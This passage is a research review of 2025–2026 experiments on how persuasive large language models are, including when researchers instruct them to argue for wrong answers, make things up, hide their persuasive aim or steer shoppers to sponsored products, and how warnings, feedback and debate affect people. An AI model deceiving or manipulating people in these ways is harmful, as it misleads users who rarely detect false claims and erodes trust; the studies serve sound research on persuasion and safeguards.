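The team revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. The new version, by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, has a different first author and adds a second experiment, which used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3. The table shows how much each persuader changed the percentage of correct answers, compared with people who took the quiz alone.

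| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer (percentage points) | Arguing for the wrong answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 |

Both AI models did more harm when they misled people than good when they helped. By another measure, however, Claude seems more persuasive when it is right. When it argued for the correct answer to a quiz question, quiz-takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time, compared with 45.7% when it argued for a wrong one.

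Neither comparison is a fair test, because people who took the first quiz without a persuader already got 70.2% of the answers right. The second measure favors truthful persuaders, since most people would have agreed with them anyway. The first favors deceptive persuaders, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a truthful persuader could raise the score by at most 29.8 points, while a deceptive one could lower it by 70.2. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible change when it was truthful and 22% when it was deceptive. This gap may not mean that Claude argues better for the truth, because people who would have answered wrongly may have been guessing, and guessers are probably easier to persuade.

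When about half of people answer a question correctly, AI has as much room to raise accuracy as to lower it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions close to that level and found that AI was more persuasive when arguing for true answers than for false ones only when people were already confident in their own answer.

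Truthful persuasion held up better than deceptive persuasion over the course of the quiz. When Claude argued for wrong answers, the rate at which people followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not decline significantly. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. Human persuaders did not lose influence with either right or wrong answers, so the quiz-takers seem to have grown wary of the AI models in particular. These analyses were exploratory, and a ten-question quiz is too short to show whether a deceptive AI would eventually lose all its influence.

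## Can people tell when a persuasive AI is wrong?

People seldom notice when a persuasive AI gets its facts wrong, and they may keep following an AI that is always wrong unless someone shows them the right answers. Warning people beforehand makes them harder to persuade, but the two main experiments on warnings did not test whether it helps them tell true claims from false ones.

### More claims, true or false

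*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the most extensive evidence, reporting four experiments by a team led by Kobi Hackenburg. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with an AI or a human persuader without being told which. Most conversations concerned one of ten British policy proposals. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, some of whom competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the policy conversations, the AI models used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in 2025.

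AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 to 6.0 points, depending on the analysis, and the canvassers by 5.9. The team then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have written at key moments. They still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI's messages normally ran to nearly 300 words and appeared almost instantly. The gap closed only when the team limited them to about 55 words and delayed each one by a minute and a half. Under those limits, the AI lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters.

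The slower AI made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. The team takes this to suggest that the number of claims persuades people, whether or not the claims are accurate.

This fits the 2025 finding on information density, but not the further analysis in which accurate claims seemed to account for nearly all the persuasion. Thirteen averages cannot settle the disagreement, because the total number of claims and the number of accurate claims usually rise together, and nobody randomly varied whether the claims were true.

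The listeners' own ratings are more direct evidence. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was also just as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Errors by the automated fact-checker would weaken the first correlation, as would measuring suspicion with a single question, but it should still have been much higher if listeners were good at spotting false claims.

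Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate, so listeners would not necessarily have heard fewer false claims from a human. How much false information people hear depends heavily on which model the persuader uses, and they would have difficulty working that out from the conversation.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Among the people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting good or harm, whether it is honest or dishonest. The team did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

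### Learning which adviser to trust

People in the British experiments could not easily find out that an AI had misled them. Jones and colleagues instead used 30 two-option questions with known answers. One asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size.

Each participant answered all the questions, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. Depending on the participant, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong over the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

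The table shows how often participants followed the AI in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Confidence in own answer | Correct answers shown? | AI had always been right | AI had been right half the time | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | High | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
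| 3 | High | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Seeing the correct answers made a large difference. In Experiment 3, participants who saw them followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong assistant 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants didn't see the correct answers, an assistant could give four wrong answers in a row and keep its influence.

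But in Experiment 3 the fifth piece of advice was always wrong, even when it came from the "reliable" assistant. After seeing that the assistant had been right four times, 67% gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of, compared with 38% when they had no confirmation of its record. People learned from feedback how far to trust the assistant, but not how to judge the argument in front of them. The feedback also seems to have made a previously accurate assistant's first falsehood more persuasive.

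Instead of a conversation, some participants got a one-line hint that named an answer. When they received feedback, they followed hints from a reliable source 25% of the time and from an unreliable one 6% of the time. Hints were less persuasive than conversations, but a good record made both more persuasive, so people probably used the record as a simple cue.

Participants sometimes had doubts that they did not act on. In Experiment 2, where nobody saw the correct answers, they estimated that the reliable assistant had been wrong less often than the others, but followed all three about equally. In Experiment 1, they gave the assistant that was always wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, then followed it 61% of the time. They also rated it about equally likely that this assistant was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

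The samples were small and unrepresentative. The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. In Experiment 3, the comparison between 67% and 21% is based on 106 students, and the one between 38% and 48% on 97. The students earned nothing extra for correct answers, and conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average. People deciding about their own health or savings might check more carefully. A fourth experiment, with older adults recruited online, again found that people who saw the correct answers relied more on an AI with a better record. But everyone in that experiment saw the correct answers, so the more worrying result, from people who didn't see them, comes only from students.

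### When the truth has an advantage

Participants were better at judging the AI's arguments when they were already confident in their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and the AI's record could not explain the result. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. They estimated with a statistical model that this gap was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

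Nearly all of this advantage came from people whose original answer was correct. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted chance of talking them out of that answer fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, the chance of talking them into the right answer fell only from 83% to 77%. Confidence therefore seems to make people harder to persuade mainly when they have some knowledge to support it.

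Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, though, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they are unsure of, and the truth had almost no advantage when participants were unsure. The analysis was exploratory.

The truth advantage may also depend on conversation. In Experiment 3, among participants who received no feedback, the AI succeeded before the final question 81% of the time when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones. With one-line hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. These figures partly reflect the assistant's record as well as the truth of its advice, but the contrast makes sense if false answers are harder to defend under questioning.

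One question, for example, was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches its final size on day 10. It asked when the starter was half that size, and the correct answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Most false answers were easier to defend. Across all conversations in which the AI argued for a false answer, it conceded in only 8%.

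Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human persuaders. On the final question, people persuaded others 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time, respectively, and this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The advantage of arguing for the truth looks larger for humans, but the difference between the two gaps was also not significant, so the experiment does not establish that AI is better than people at making falsehoods convincing.

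It does suggest one possible reason, which is that people may struggle to sound convincing when they know they are wrong. Human persuaders did worst when they had to argue for a false answer they had rejected, succeeding only 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they believed the false answer.

Even when they were arguing for the truth, human persuaders made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One person, for example, wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall".

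In the student experiments, those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly to begin with, but they were not measurably harder to persuade. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

### Warnings

A warning makes people more discerning if it protects them from false or misleading arguments more than it stops them from learning from good ones. If it makes all arguments equally less persuasive, people who heed it will also reject evidence they should have accepted. Measuring only how much less people change their minds cannot distinguish these two effects.

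Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing this is enough to protect people from persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot arguing for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and a second saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions and an explanation that it would try to change their opinion and had been instructed to hide that aim.

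The AI label made no difference, probably because about 98% of people recognized that they were talking to an AI anyway. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw this disclosure also reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments, and about twice as many openly disagreed with the chatbot.

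An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims accurate, so people had few false claims to catch and were mostly resisting accurate information. Some of that resistance may have been sensible, since accurate claims can still add up to a one-sided case, and people have good reason to discount claims when they learn that someone chose them to persuade. The experiment cannot show whether people discounted weaker arguments more than stronger ones. It also cannot separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim from the effect of learning that it had been told to conceal that aim.

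In the 2025 British experiments, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same facts-and-evidence prompt and checking method, but their newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was more accurate, and it also made more claims per message than the average in those experiments. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of issues and checked the claims more than a year apart. Still, it suggests that a model can now supply many facts without making nearly as many of them up.

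In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a more general message in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side of an issue. Participants then discussed politics with a model that usually argued against their position. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference.

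The warnings clearly reduced how much people changed their opinions, but the size of the reduction depends on how it is averaged. The average percentage reduction across topics and types of argument was 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In points, the average reduction was 2.1. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so by this measure the warnings removed closer to a quarter of the effect, although the 8.4 figure is very uncertain.

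The warning did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. This is mildly reassuring, but people can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss good and bad arguments alike. In the first experiment, the model used either facts or emotional appeals. One might expect a warning that made people more discerning to weaken the emotional appeals more, but the researchers found no significant variation in its effect across topics and types of argument. They leave the question of discernment to future work.

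In the earlier *Just the facts* experiment, telling people what the AI was trying to do hardly affected its success at debunking. If warnings weaken one-sided political arguments but not strong factual rebuttals, people aren't just resisting everything the AI says. But the experiments on these two kinds of argument differed in their topics, models and wording. A proper test would give the same warning to people talking with a debunking AI and to people talking with one that promotes conspiracy theories.

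Warnings may also be less effective outside politics. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot steered people towards sponsored products. An explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered its success rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, which was not a significant change.

### Hearing both sides

When two AIs argue for opposite answers, the listener has help finding the flaws in a false argument. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that such debates helped less capable judges find the right answer, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. However, the debaters could read a source text hidden from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), the debaters had no hidden text, and human judges still improved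 from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after reading a debate. They did not improve after hearing from a single AI adviser.
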